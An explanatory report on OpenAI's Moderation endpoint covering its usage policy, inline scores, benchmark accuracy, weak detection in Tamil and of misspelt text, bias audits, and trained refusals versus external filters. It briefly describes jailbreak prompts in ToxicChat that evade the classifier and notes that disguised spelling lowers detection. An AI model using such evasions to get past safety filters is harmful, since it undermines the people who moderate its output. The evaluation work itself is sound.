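A developer asked OpenAI to add a profanity category, and it hasn't. Ruby_coder suggested putting a simple word filter in front of the model. Word lists are poor at detecting hate, but they work better for swearing because the developer objects to the word itself. The filter would still need to allow for other languages, or it could block "cum", the Romanian word for "how".

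OpenAI later added a harassment category, which may catch this insult because it is aimed at a person. A swearword used for emphasis, as in praise for a film, still fits no category.

### Who may use it, and for what

The endpoint has always been free for checking the inputs and outputs of OpenAI's API. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Releases New & Improved GPT-Based Moderation Tools*, published the day after the launch, reports that OpenAI required many applications to use the endpoint.

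Accounts conflict on whether developers could originally use the endpoint to check third-party text. The launch post by Markov and colleagues now reads, "We currently do not support monitoring of third-party traffic." But Weights & Biases reported that developers could check such text for a fee in a restricted beta test. SiliconANGLE also mentioned a fee and named one customer, the anonymous messaging app NGL, which used the endpoint to detect bullying and hateful language among teenagers. NGL said the endpoint handled new slang unusually well.

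OpenAI most likely edited the post after the launch. Two outlets reported the same paid option within about a day, and SiliconANGLE's details about NGL are missing from the current text. It is unclear when OpenAI dropped the option, but by December 2023 it disallowed other uses in its documentation.

The ban then gradually disappeared from the documentation without a clear announcement. In February 2024 a developer noticed that the sentence was gone from the guide, but a reply in *Has the moderation API changed to be allowed for all use cases?* pointed out that it was still on a help page. Later that year the guide described the endpoint as "free to use for most developers", and participants in *Can I use Open AI Moderation API agaist non-Open AI content?* disagreed about what that meant. Some expected OpenAI to start charging for other uses. By then OpenAI had also reworded the help page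 to say the endpoint was free for "OpenAI API users", which another participant compared to a shop's sign that the bathroom is for customers only.

OpenAI's September 2024 announcement is better evidence that the policy had changed. It approvingly describes how ElevenLabs, which makes AI audio products, uses the endpoint with its own tools to scan their output. In March 2025 a developer posted a reply from OpenAI's support team in *Is the moderation API available for non OpenAI related content?* The reply confirmed that the endpoint was for both OpenAI and non-OpenAI content.

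The endpoint is still free, but OpenAI limits how many requests a developer can make in a given time, depending on their usage tier. According to OpenAI's *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?*, moderation requests don't count towards a customer's monthly usage limit.

### Scores that arrive with the answer

Since 4 June 2026, developers have been able to get moderation scores in the same response as a model's answer, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The developer adds a moderation setting to the request, and the API returns the answer with separate results for the input and the output. This saves a separate moderation request, but the model answers even if the input is flagged.

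In the forum thread *New feature*, a developer objected that the option would let customers discover a harmful input only after the model had processed it, when their accounts might already be at risk. Someone who appears to be on OpenAI's staff confirmed that the scores don't stop the model, and recommended screening inputs by sending them to the standalone endpoint first. Another participant liked the new option for chains of requests in which one answer becomes the next input, because the application gets the answer's scores before passing the answer on.

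The scores arrive only once the answer is complete. Many chat applications display an answer word by word as the model writes it, so a user could read an entire harmful answer before the application received the flag. To prevent this, the developer has to withhold the text until the scores arrive, which makes the application feel slower.

The check can also fail, and the response then contains an error message instead of scores. The developer then has to decide whether to show an unchecked answer. OpenAI's sample code stops with an error.

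A flagged answer may also be acceptable. OpenAI warns that a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. Its sample request asks the model to refuse someone who wants instructions for making a weapon and to suggest something safer. An application that blocked every flagged answer might hide a good refusal. This is one reason OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals and not as "an automatic blocking decision".

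## How accurate is the endpoint?

The endpoint's accuracy depends heavily on whose definition of harm a test uses. On English text labelled by OpenAI's own definitions, its scores separate undesired from harmless text fairly well. In outside researchers' tests, it has often missed a large share of what they counted as harmful. Some of that content fell outside the endpoint's categories, but some was content it was supposed to catch. Results from before September 2024 concern older models and are now mainly of historical interest.

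### OpenAI's comparison with Perspective

Markov and colleagues compared the 2022 classifier with Perspective, the comment-scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit. The table shows each tool's AUPRC. An asterisk marks an approximate match, used where the tool had no exact equivalent of the label.

| Test set | Label | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public set | Sexual | .871* | .970 |
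| OpenAI's public set | Hate | .691 | .797 |
| OpenAI's public set | Violence | .520 | .737 |
| OpenAI's public set | Harassment | .390* | .619 |
| Jigsaw | Identity hate | .664 | .689 |
| Jigsaw | Insult | .881 | .855 |
| Jigsaw | Obscene | .950 | .835* |
| Jigsaw | Threat | .749 | .614* |
| Jigsaw | Toxic | .977 | .930* |
| TweetEval | Hate | .596 | .647 |
| TweetEval | Offensive | .792* | .702* |
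| Stormfront | Hate | .875 | .905 |
| Reddit | Sexual | .896* | .942* |

The Jigsaw set contains 5,000 comments sampled from the toxic comment competition. TweetEval consists of tweets, and the 478 Stormfront texts come from a white supremacist forum. The 5,000 Reddit posts were labeled sexual or not based on the subreddit they appeared in, so those labels are rough.

OpenAI's classifier did better on every label in OpenAI's test set, and Perspective did better on four of the five labels in Jigsaw's. This is to be expected, because a classifier learns the definitions its own labellers used. If a test set uses different definitions, some of the classifier's correct answers count as mistakes. For example, Jigsaw's labellers might well call a comment obscene if it uses a swearword to praise a film. OpenAI's taxonomy has no category for swearing, so Markov and colleagues used the score for sexual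 content as the nearest match. A low sexual score for that comment would be right by OpenAI's definitions but would count as a miss.

The approximate matches could hurt Perspective's results too. For OpenAI's sexual label, the researchers took the highest of Perspective's scores for sexually explicit text, profanity and flirtation, so the same film review could count as a false alarm. The violence result is also weaker than its lack of an asterisk suggests, because the researchers used Perspective's score for threats, which they acknowledge in the appendix doesn't cover graphic violence.

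Hate is the fairest comparison because both tools had a score for it. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on all four test sets, by about 0.11 on OpenAI's own set and by 0.02 to 0.05 on the others. The Stormfront set is small, so the lead there could be due to chance. But OpenAI had not trained on TweetEval or Stormfront, so the results on those sets are better evidence than the larger lead on its own set.

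OpenAI also tested the classifier on customers' texts, which would be more informative for most developers than tweets. It withheld that test set for privacy and legal reasons, so nobody outside the company can check the results.

### The public test set

The public set contains 1,680 texts, which OpenAI took from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from the output of language models. Each text has labels based on OpenAI's taxonomy, and about 4% of the texts are not in English. The set contains no customer traffic, so it can't show how the classifier handles the long prompts that customers send.

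Meta used the set to test Llama Guard, a classifier it released in December 2023. Llama Guard takes its list of forbidden content as part of the input, so a developer can swap Meta's definitions for someone else's. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports these results on OpenAI's set, with a text counting as undesired if it belongs to any category:

| Classifier | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with Meta's definitions | .837 |
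| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories | .847 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories and a few examples of each | .872 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | .856 |

Llama Guard overtook OpenAI's endpoint on OpenAI's own data, without retraining, once it had a better description of what OpenAI wanted to flag. On Meta's test set, which used Meta's definitions, Llama Guard scored .945 and the endpoint scored .764.

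Part of that gap comes from prompts about subjects for which the endpoint had no category. For guns and illegal weapons, its AUPRC was .035, compared with about .02 for random guessing. For drugs, it was .085, compared with about .07 for guessing. These scores don't measure how well the endpoint detected the content it was designed to detect.

The endpoint did have categories for sexual content and self-harm, but it scored .231 on sexual prompts, against Llama Guard's .692, and .417 on self-harm, against .842. Meta's definitions may have differed from OpenAI's, and there were probably only about 20 self-harm prompts in the test. But the endpoint probably also missed things it should have caught.

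### Real prompts and cautious flags

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported the most discouraging early result. It used 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in spring 2023. Perspective screened out many of the prompts that looked clearly harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest. About 7.1% of all the prompts were toxic.

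On the hand-labelled part of Lin and colleagues' test data, OpenAI's endpoint had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%, so its flags were usually right but it missed nearly nine in ten toxic prompts. Perspective's recall was even lower, at 2.7%. Lin and colleagues don't name the version of the endpoint they tested, but their work predates the 2024 model.

Part of the problem could have been jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. They can look harmless, and the endpoint has no category for them. But they made up only about a quarter of the toxic prompts. The endpoint caught 10.5% of them, and leaving them out would raise its recall only to about 12%.

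The researchers also defined toxicity differently from OpenAI, so some of the missed prompts may have been acceptable under OpenAI's rules. But the cut-off scores were probably a large part of the problem. In Meta's test on ToxicChat, the endpoint had an AUPRC of .588, against Llama Guard's .626. Random guessing would have scored about .07. So the endpoint gave many toxic prompts higher scores than harmless ones, but most of those scores were too low to trigger a flag.

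*Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) also reports that relying on OpenAI's flag led to too many false negatives, so it uses the highest category score instead. In *AEGIS* (2024), NVIDIA tested several classifiers on its own data, and the endpoint had an AUPRC of .895 but an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only .34. This suggests that the endpoint ranks texts well but has a badly placed threshold. Developers could therefore have caught more by applying a lower threshold to the scores, though they would also have had more false alarms.

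In *Advancing Content Moderation*, AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers on material that included tweets and descriptions of adult articles. General language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 outperformed two specialised moderation models, OpenAI's and Llama Guard 3.

### OpenAI's scores for the 2024 model

OpenAI's June 2026 information sheet gives an AUPRC for each category, from tests OpenAI ran when it released the model in September 2024. These figures are self-reported and cover only text. The table lists them beside the 2022 results on the public set.

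| Category | 2022 model | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| sexual | .970 | .950 |
| sexual/minors | .764 | .872 |
| hate | .797 | .790 |
| hate/threatening | .727 | .711 |
| violence | .737 | .875 |
| violence/graphic | .606 | .822 |
| self-harm | .807 | .841 |
| self-harm/intent | – | .826 |
| self-harm/instructions | – | .673 |
| harassment | .619 | .832 |
| harassment/threatening | – | .637 |
| illicit | – | .747 |
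| illicit/violent | – | .725 |

The new model's scores are much higher for violence and harassment and no higher for hate, but the two columns may not come from the same test. OpenAI doesn't state clearly which data it used. It mentions the public set, which has labels for only the eight older categories, so the other five scores must come from additional labels or different texts. OpenAI had also broadened its definitions of violence and harassment since 2022, and a broader category can be easier to recognise.

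The endpoint scores lowest on threatening harassment and self-harm instructions. A developer who depends on either category has more reason to test it than one who only wants to filter out erotica. A low score may partly reflect a category's rarity in the test data, but OpenAI doesn't report how often each category appears there.

### Independent tests of the 2024 model

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Singapore government's technology agency, GovTech, compared the new model with GovTech's own classifier and several commercial and open ones. The paper counted a text as flagged if any relevant category scored above 0.5, instead of using OpenAI's flags. On OpenAI's public set, the endpoint had an F1 of 77.1 out of 100, while Llama Guard 3 scored 82.2. So at that threshold, at least, OpenAI's classifier no longer had a clear advantage even on OpenAI's own data.

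The endpoint scored 65.4 on BeaverTails, an English test set that covers subjects such as drug abuse and financial crime. It scored 81.0 on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only unsafe English prompts.

A much larger test gave far worse results. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-Guard*, built a dataset of more than 100,000 examples from over 150 policy documents, including social networks' rules, companies' codes of conduct and the EU's AI Act. Language models wrote an example that broke a given rule and then a harmless counterpart on the same topic. The researchers ran 19 guardrails, a common name for external filters, on the results. This table shows the recall of OpenAI's older text-only model and the 2024 model in some of the areas they tested:

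| Area | Older model | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, three types of platform | 6–7% | 14–18% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.4% | 46.9% |
| Finance | 0% | 9.1% |
| Law | 0% | 4.8% |
| Education | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Code generation | 0% | 0.1% |

Most of these failures occur because the test's policies differ from OpenAI's. The finance examples include insider trading, the education examples include cheating, and the code examples include insecure programs. None of the endpoint's 13 categories covers insecure code, so a recall of 0.1% on the code examples is close to correct under OpenAI's definitions. The cybersecurity result supports this explanation. The 2024 model improved on malware and phishing, probably largely because it was the first with a category for illicit instructions.

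The endpoint's misses on social media are harder to excuse, because platforms' rules cover hate, harassment and sexual content, which the endpoint is meant to detect. The rules also cover offences such as impersonation, which the endpoint doesn't, and Kang and colleagues found that guardrails in general did much worse on impersonation than on hate speech. LLM Guard, a filter using GPT-4o, caught 78–83% of the social media violations. OpenAI also built its moderation model on GPT-4o, so the underlying model could probably recognise many of these violations. The endpoint may have missed them because of its narrower categories, training or cut-offs.

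Two of the paper's authors work for Virtue AI, which sells guardrails, and the GovTech researchers tested competitors to their own product. Both teams had some choice over what to test and how, though neither fact invalidates the results.

Detection failures are easiest to identify when the policy stays the same and only the wording changes. Tan and colleagues tested the endpoint this way on texts in Singlish, Singapore's everyday mixture of English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They made five copies of each text and added random misspellings and changes to punctuation and capitalisation. The endpoint's F1 fell from 64.0 to 52.2, while their own classifier lost only 1.5 points. Misspelling a threat doesn't make it harmless, so the drop can't be a difference of opinion about what counts as harm. The 2022 model had also handled disguised spelling poorly.

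### Other languages

Only about 5% of the 2022 classifier's training examples were in languages other than English. Markov and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not yet rigorously tested or improved the classifier in those languages, because the vast majority of its customers' texts were in English.

OpenAI reported that in an internal test of 40 languages, the 2024 model improved on the previous model by 42% overall and did better in 98% of the languages. It scored higher in Spanish, Chinese, Indonesian and six other languages than the old model had in English. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times the old score), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times).

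Those multiples are large partly because the old model performed poorly. OpenAI measured performance with a form of AUPRC, which can't exceed 1, so the old model's score for Telugu was at most about 0.16. OpenAI hasn't published the test data, and the improvement in a language doesn't show whether the new model is good enough to use in that language.

The GovTech team's RabakBench dataset contains 1,341 texts in Singlish, with translations of each into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The endpoint's F1 was 64.0 in Singlish and in the high 60s in Chinese and Malay, but only 7.4 in Tamil. Because the texts and labels were the same in every language, a difference in policy can't explain the low Tamil score.

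Bad translation could be part of the explanation, since GPT-4o mini produced the Tamil versions. But Google's Model Armor scored 73.4 on the same Tamil texts, so the harmful meaning must have survived in many of them. On two other Singaporean datasets, the endpoint's Tamil scores were 3.8 and 1.3.

Native speakers also wrote 391 new test cases for the GovTech team. The endpoint classified 36.1% of the Tamil cases correctly, while a filter that never flagged anything would have scored 33.3%. The endpoint did better in Malay (39.8%) and Chinese (53.8%), where such a filter would have scored only about 16%. The writers tried to make their cases tricky, so ordinary messages should be easier to classify.

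These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's. Tamil may have improved less than the related language Telugu. OpenAI also measured how well the scores ranked texts, while Tan and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5. If the model gives most of the harmful Tamil texts a score of 0.2 and most of the harmless ones 0.05, it ranks them well, but a threshold of 0.5 misses those harmful texts. A developer with Tamil users could check for this by comparing the scores of harmful and harmless Tamil texts.

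In *Lost in Localization* (2025), Chua, Tan and colleagues ran 13 guardrails on RabakBench. The endpoint's average F1 across the four languages was 51.1. The two highest averages were 82.3 for Qwen3Guard and 81.7 for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI.

That ranking should be read with care because the team deliberately included texts that existing guardrails, including OpenAI's, had misclassified. About 77% of the texts are also unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would get an F1 of about 87 and beat every guardrail's average. The test therefore favors filters that flag freely, and it can't show which would raise the fewest false alarms on mostly harmless traffic.

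### What to expect on real traffic

A developer can expect the scores to be useful for finding sexual, hateful and violent text if its users write plain English and its rules resemble OpenAI's. The figures give much less reason to rely on the endpoint for misspelt text, some smaller languages, or offences outside its categories. The developer also can't use them to predict the precision or recall it will get.

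The share of messages flagged varies between chatbots. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that the endpoint flagged 2.9% of users' messages as toxic in a new collection of conversations. The figure was 3.08% in an older collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 6.05% in another, WildChat. Precision probably varies too, because it falls as undesired text becomes rarer. If the error rates from ToxicChat held on a site where toxic text was a tenth as common, precision would drop from 84% to about a third.

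Developers can measure precision on their own traffic without much work. If people read 200 randomly chosen flagged messages and agree with 150 of the flags, precision is about 75%, give or take 6 percentage points.

Recall is much harder to measure, because the missed messages are scattered among a great many harmless ones. Suppose the endpoint flags 3,000 of 100,000 messages, 2,250 of them correctly. The developer then has people read 1,000 unflagged messages, and they find five that should have been flagged. At that rate, there would be about 485 misses among the 97,000 unflagged messages, and recall would be about 82%. But with only five misses found, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 94%. Reading more of the unflagged messages with fairly high scores would narrow the range, since most of the misses are probably there. In a language where the endpoint gives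 harmful text very low scores, though, finding the misses would require a larger random sample.

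## Does the endpoint treat groups of people alike?

No version of the endpoint that researchers have audited treats all groups alike. Its scores can change when one group's name replaces another's in the same sentence, and its mistakes affect some groups more than others. The size of the measured differences depends on the group, the kind of text, and how the researchers defined equal treatment. Most of the evidence is about models that OpenAI has since replaced.

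### One bias, two kinds of harm

Markov and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their classifier was still biased, even after template training meant to stop mistakes like labelling "black women." as hateful. The model OpenAI released could give a text a higher hate score if it contained "gay", and a higher sexual score if it contained "her". They attribute the bias to training data from the internet, which can reflect social prejudice. They also warn that classifiers like this one can raise more false alarms in discussions of groups often targeted by hate.

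The paper gives no measurements of this bias, so readers can't tell whether "gay" typically added 0.01 to a score or 0.40.

Such bias can harm a group in two ways. If the classifier flags harmless text by or about the group, its members' messages may be blocked, or a chatbot may be unable to write stories about them. If the classifier misses hatred aimed at the group, its members have to read it.

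The same bias can make the classifier wrongly flag harmless messages about a group and also catch more insults against it. Suppose the word "gay" adds 0.10 to the hate score and the threshold is 0.50 (both figures are invented). A harmless message and an insult that would each have scored 0.42 without the word now score 0.52, so both are flagged. The same insult to a group whose name adds nothing to the score gets through. A researcher who tested only harmless messages would conclude that the classifier was biased against gay people, while one who tested only insults would conclude that it favoured them.

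### The same insult with a different target

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, attached negative adjectives to groups defined by race, gender, religion and other traits, and compared how often OpenAI's moderation system classified the resulting insults as hateful. Duggan (2023) reported his findings in February 2023, and Rozado (2023) gave a fuller account in *Danger in the Machine* that March.

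The system was less likely to flag hateful comments about white people, men and Republicans, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Popular AI Less Likely To Flag ‘Hateful Content’ That Targets Whites, Republicans*. TechStory quotes Rozado's conclusion that the system often, though not always, gave more protection to groups that the political left regards as disadvantaged. He called political affiliation an exception, because the system was more permissive of insults to conservatives than to liberals.

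These differences don't follow from OpenAI's written rules. Its definition of hate lists race and gender without favoring any particular group, so an insult to men should count as much as the same insult to women. Political affiliation isn't on the list, so the definition gives no reason to treat Republicans and Democrats differently. The political gap more likely came from patterns in the training data or the labels.

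Rozado's test used short sentences consisting of a group and an adjective, so the group's name may have affected the results more than it would in a long message. The test also couldn't measure false alarms on harmless text. Duggan describes the sentences as prompts for ChatGPT, but the Manhattan Institute, the conservative American think tank that published the report, describes the moderation system, tested as of January 2023, as a separate component. OpenAI has since replaced the model Rozado tested.

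Fasching and Lelkes (2025) applied the same idea to the current model on a much larger scale in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, an audit using 958,500 hateful sentences built from interchangeable parts. Each sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, and made a hostile claim, such as that the group was ruining the country. Most then added a call to action, ranging from protest to extermination. The groups included Muslims, blind people, Ivy League students and Nazis. Each group appeared in 7,668 sentences, which were identical across groups except for the group's name.

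Fasching and Lelkes scored the sentences with seven systems, including OpenAI's omni-moderation-latest, a rival endpoint from the French company Mistral, and several general language models. The table shows average hate scores from six of the systems for two of the groups.

| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation endpoint | .970 | .943 | .027 |
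| OpenAI's Moderation endpoint | .814 | .417 | .397 |
| DeepSeek V3 | .711 | .646 | .065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .642 | .538 | .104 |
| GPT-4o | .588 | .464 | .124 |
| Perspective | .588 | .508 | .080 |

OpenAI's endpoint has by far the largest difference, but much of it may result from OpenAI's definition of hate, which covers religion but not political views. The researchers' prompt asked the general language models to rate hate speech without defining it. The endpoint might also have scored insults to "woke people" as harassment, but the study did not analyse harassment scores.

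Fasching and Lelkes call OpenAI's endpoint one of the less consistent systems because its scores varied the most. The middle half of its scores spanned 0.747, against 0.014 for Mistral's endpoint. This is weak evidence of unfairness, because the test sentences ranged from complaints that a group was too sensitive to calls for its extermination, and a good classifier should score these differently. Mistral's scores varied little because nearly all of them were close to 1.

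The averages for each group are better evidence, since the sentences were identical apart from the group's name. Fasching and Lelkes also estimated each system's cut-off, the score at which it flagged a sentence. The cut-off for OpenAI's endpoint was about 0.40 whichever group the sentence named, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other general models had different cut-offs for different groups. So any unequal treatment by the endpoint comes from its scores.

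The sentences are all artificial and in English. Some make little sense, such as the claim that women need to go back to where they came from.

### Harmless text that gets flagged

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) studied only false positives. They worried that chatbots with moderation filters might be unable to tell some people's stories. They ran five moderation services on seven datasets, with about 544,000 comments, tweets and other short texts, and about 24,000 longer texts, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes.

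The researchers tagged the texts with nine groups: men, women, white, non-white, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT and disabled people. For most of the short texts, they used existing tags or searched for words that named a group. For films, they used outside lists, including a list of films in which two named women talk to each other about something other than a man.

Their main measure is a ratio:

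speech suppression = false positive rate for the group / false positive rate for the whole dataset

A value of 2 means the service wrongly flags harmless text about the group twice as often as harmless text in general. On the short texts, the highest value for OpenAI's flags was 2.19, for non-Christian religions. The endpoint's overall false positive rate on the short texts was about 20%, so it wrongly flagged roughly 44% of the harmless ones about these religions.

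The researchers also fitted a regression to separate the effect of each group from the effects of text length, slurs, type of dataset and the other groups. The middle column below shows the results for OpenAI as odds ratios. With an odds ratio of 3, a 20% chance of a wrong flag would rise to about 43%. The last column shows the speech suppression ratio on artificial template sentences in which only the group's name changes.

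| Group in the text | Odds ratio for a wrong flag, all data | Suppression ratio, templates only |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Christian | 3.1 | 0.10 |
| Women | 2.0 | 0 |
| LGBT | 1.7 | 3.59 |
| Men | 1.6 | 0 |
| White | 1.6 | 0 |
| Non-white | 1.4 | 0 |
| Christian | 1.2 | 0 |
| Straight | 1.0 | 1.83 |
| Disability | 0.9 | 0 |

The templates resemble the synthetic sentences that OpenAI used in training to reduce bias. That training seems to have worked on similar sentences for most groups, but not for words about sexual orientation. For non-Christian religions, it apparently didn't carry over to real text. The endpoint almost never wrongly flagged a template that named one of these religions, yet texts about them had the highest odds of a wrong flag overall. The wrong flags are therefore more likely to come from what people write around the word "Muslim" than from the word alone.

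Sentences about different groups can also receive different scores even when the endpoint flags them equally often. OpenAI's endpoint flagged none of the harmless templates about disability, but their typical score was 1.8 times that of the harmless templates as a whole. A developer who set a lower threshold than OpenAI's might wrongly flag them.

The categories of wrong flags matched familiar stereotypes. Across the services that report categories, text about disability was more likely than other text to be flagged as self-harm, text about non-Christian religions as hate, and text about sexual orientation, whether gay or straight, as sexual content.

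Some of these false positives may have been correct flags, however. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 of OpenAI's false positives from the short texts and found that 42 were about politics and 23 expressed prejudice against a named group. The original labellers had considered those 23 texts acceptable, but OpenAI's definition of hate includes derogatory stereotypes. If the sample is typical, nearly half of the false positives on short texts could be disagreements about what counts as hate.

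The film summaries raise a similar problem. The researchers counted a summary as harmless if the film was suitable for 13-year-olds, but such films can contain shootings, and OpenAI has a category for violence. On the longer texts, the highest ratio for OpenAI's flags was 5.05, for men, but films about men may contain more fighting. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute these flags to the group alone.

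They gathered the film and television data in summer 2024, so their results most likely concern the text-only model that OpenAI replaced that September. Fasching and Lelkes also tested the current model on 318,750 positive sentences, such as ones calling a group great people, and the results are somewhat reassuring. When a sentence contained no slur, OpenAI's average hate scores were very low, even for praise of Ku Klux Klan members (0.03). Mistral's endpoint scored that praise above 0.99, apparently because it relied heavily on the group's name.

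But praise is the easiest kind of harmless text to recognise. Most of the false alarms Proebsting and colleagues found were political arguments, which Fasching and Lelkes didn't test.

In tests, OpenAI's endpoint gave positive sentences containing a slur for Black people an average score between 0.018 and 0.142, depending on the slur, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave them between 0.855 and 0.998. The endpoint's low scores help people who use a reclaimed slur with affection, but they also let a stranger use the slur as long as the rest of the sentence is complimentary.

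### Hatred that gets through

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, measured both kinds of mistake. They sent about five million queries to OpenAI, Perspective, and services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The test sets contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. OpenAI's error rates varied enormously between them:

| Test set | Type of hate speech | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed |
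|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | Explicit, short | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Civil Comments | Explicit, longer | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| SBIC | Often implied | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| ToxiGen | Implied, partly machine-written | About 3% | About 56% |

The ToxiGen row corrects what looks like a misprint. The paper gives error rates of 5.6% and 33.2%, which imply an accuracy of about 81%, but it reports 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier 2024 paper by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, gives rates of 33.2% and 56.0% for the same test, which don't match 70.3% either. Rates of 3.32% and 56.0% would, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point.

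The endpoint missed implied hatred far more often than explicit hatred. One ToxiGen sentence, for example, claims that people's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin. It contains no slur and names no race, but its meaning is plain to a reader who knows that melanin darkens skin.

Hartmann and colleagues also compared results by group, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. To get each figure, they combined texts about one group with an equal number from the whole test set. These are OpenAI's results:

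| Group | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80% | 84% | 86% |
| Black | 73% | 88% | 87% |
| Disabled | 83% | – | 93% |
| Female | 79% | 86% | 82% |
| Jewish | 77% | 93% | 86% |
| Latinx | 87% | – | 86% |
| LGBTQIA+ | 72% | 95% | 86% |
| Muslim | 74% | 93% | 85% |

The endpoint was worst at separating hateful from harmless text about LGBTQIA+ people on Civil Comments, and best at it on HateXplain. A developer therefore can't conclude from one test set that the endpoint serves a particular group badly. The figures also don't depend on a threshold, so they don't show how much hatred against each group the endpoint would miss in use. The researchers found that the services in general often missed hatred of disabled people.

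To isolate the effect of a group's name, they then took about 35,000 sentences and replaced a word for a marginalised group with one for the corresponding dominant group. Every service gave higher hate scores to words for LGBTQIA+ people. The word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24, apparently across the services, while the broader LGBTQ+ label raised them by 0.05. OpenAI's endpoint seemed the least biased of the five, although "gay" was among the words that contributed most to its false positives on ToxiGen.

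Swapping words generally made less difference in hateful sentences than in harmless ones, probably because other words had already pushed the score close to its maximum, leaving less room for a group's name to raise it. OpenAI's 2022 classifier may have learned to react to "all immigrants" from an imbalance in its training data similar to the one in HateXplain, where 85% of the sentences containing the researchers' neutral words for marginalised groups were labelled as hate speech.

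Two of the researchers read a sample of the mistakes. They classified 15% of OpenAI's false positives as neutral mentions of a group and 10% as reclaimed language. Of the hateful texts it missed, 19% relied on implication and 12% referred to the target indirectly. The researchers were unsure about many of the original labels and disagreed with others. They judged that 10% of the supposed false positives were hateful and that 12% of the supposed misses were not, so some of the measured errors are labeling errors in the test sets.

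All of these tests took place between March and August 2024, so they concern the model that OpenAI replaced that September. They covered only English.

### Equal scores or equal error rates?

The audits partly disagree because the researchers applied different standards of fairness. Rozado, Fasching and Lelkes tested whether the same sentence got the same result when only the group changed. Proebsting and colleagues tested whether the endpoint wrongly flagged harmless text about each group at the same rate. Hartmann and colleagues applied both standards and also compared how often the endpoint missed hateful text about each group.

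If a group's name raises the score, the endpoint catches more insults against that group but also flags more harmless text about it. The same bias may help explain why Rozado found too little protection for white people while Hartmann and colleagues found too many flags on harmless text about Black and gay people, although the researchers tested different versions of the endpoint.

Equal scores are an attractive standard because anyone can check whether the endpoint meets it. If a tester changes only "women" to "men" in a sentence, any difference in the score must come from that word. Nobody has to label thousands of texts or decide which groups count as disadvantaged, so labellers' politics can't affect the test. The standard also gives every individual the same protection, since someone insulted for being white is no less insulted because other groups have suffered more abuse.

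But the same words can mean different things about different groups. "They need to go back to where they came from" is a familiar demand about immigrants but close to nonsense about Ivy League students. If the classifier has to give both sentences the same score, it must either underrate the first or overrate the second. Swapping group names also can't reveal a failure to detect hatred that names no group, as in the melanin sentence.

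Requiring equal error rates avoids these problems because it compares outcomes for people in each group. They care how much abuse reaches them and how many of their own messages are removed, whatever the wording. Labellers can take history into account, so they can label a reference to gas chambers as hateful when it is aimed at Jews, even if the same remark about another group would just be puzzling.

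The weakness of this standard is that it depends on the labels. If labellers miss some hatred of disabled people, the classifier will be scored as correct when it misses it too. Error rates can also differ because one group's test texts are harder to classify. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge both problems and therefore consider word swaps arguably the more robust test.

A classifier can fail both standards even when its scores are accurate. In an invented example, a site receives 1,000 messages about group A, 100 of them hateful, and 1,000 about group B, 20 of them hateful. A certain phrase appears in 40% of the hateful messages and 20% of the harmless ones about each group.

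| Messages containing the phrase | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 40 | 8 |
| Harmless | 180 | 196 |
| Share that are hateful | 18% | 4% |

If the classifier can use only the phrase and the group, its most accurate scores are 0.18 for group A and 0.04 for group B. At a threshold of 0.10, it flags every message about group A that contains the phrase and none about group B. This catches 40 hateful messages about group A but also flags 180 harmless ones. The scores and error rates differ between the groups only because people abuse group A more often.

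This matters for the current endpoint because OpenAI calibrated its scores to match the real probability of harm. If some groups attract more hate than others in OpenAI's data, calibration could preserve a gap between them. In the example, a classifier that ignored the group's name would satisfy both standards, but its scores would be too low for group A and too high for group B. Ignoring the name works only when a phrase is equally strong evidence of hate for both groups. The remark about going back where they came from is stronger evidence for some groups than for others, so ignoring the group would lead to more mistakes.

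A developer could instead choose a separate threshold for each group to bring the error rates closer together. The endpoint doesn't report which group a text mentions, so the developer would need another tool to identify it. Separate thresholds would also treat the same score differently depending on the group, which supporters of equal scores object to.

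## How does a refusal trained into the model differ from an external filter?

A trained refusal is a reply that the language model has learned to write, whereas an external filter checks the text going into or coming out of the model without changing the model. Refusal training makes an apology the most likely response to a request for bomb-making instructions, but the model can still write the instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the capabilities of the original model "remain latent" after fine-tuning.

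### Demonstrations, rankings and rewards

The usual way to train refusals is RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, in three stages:

1. People wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
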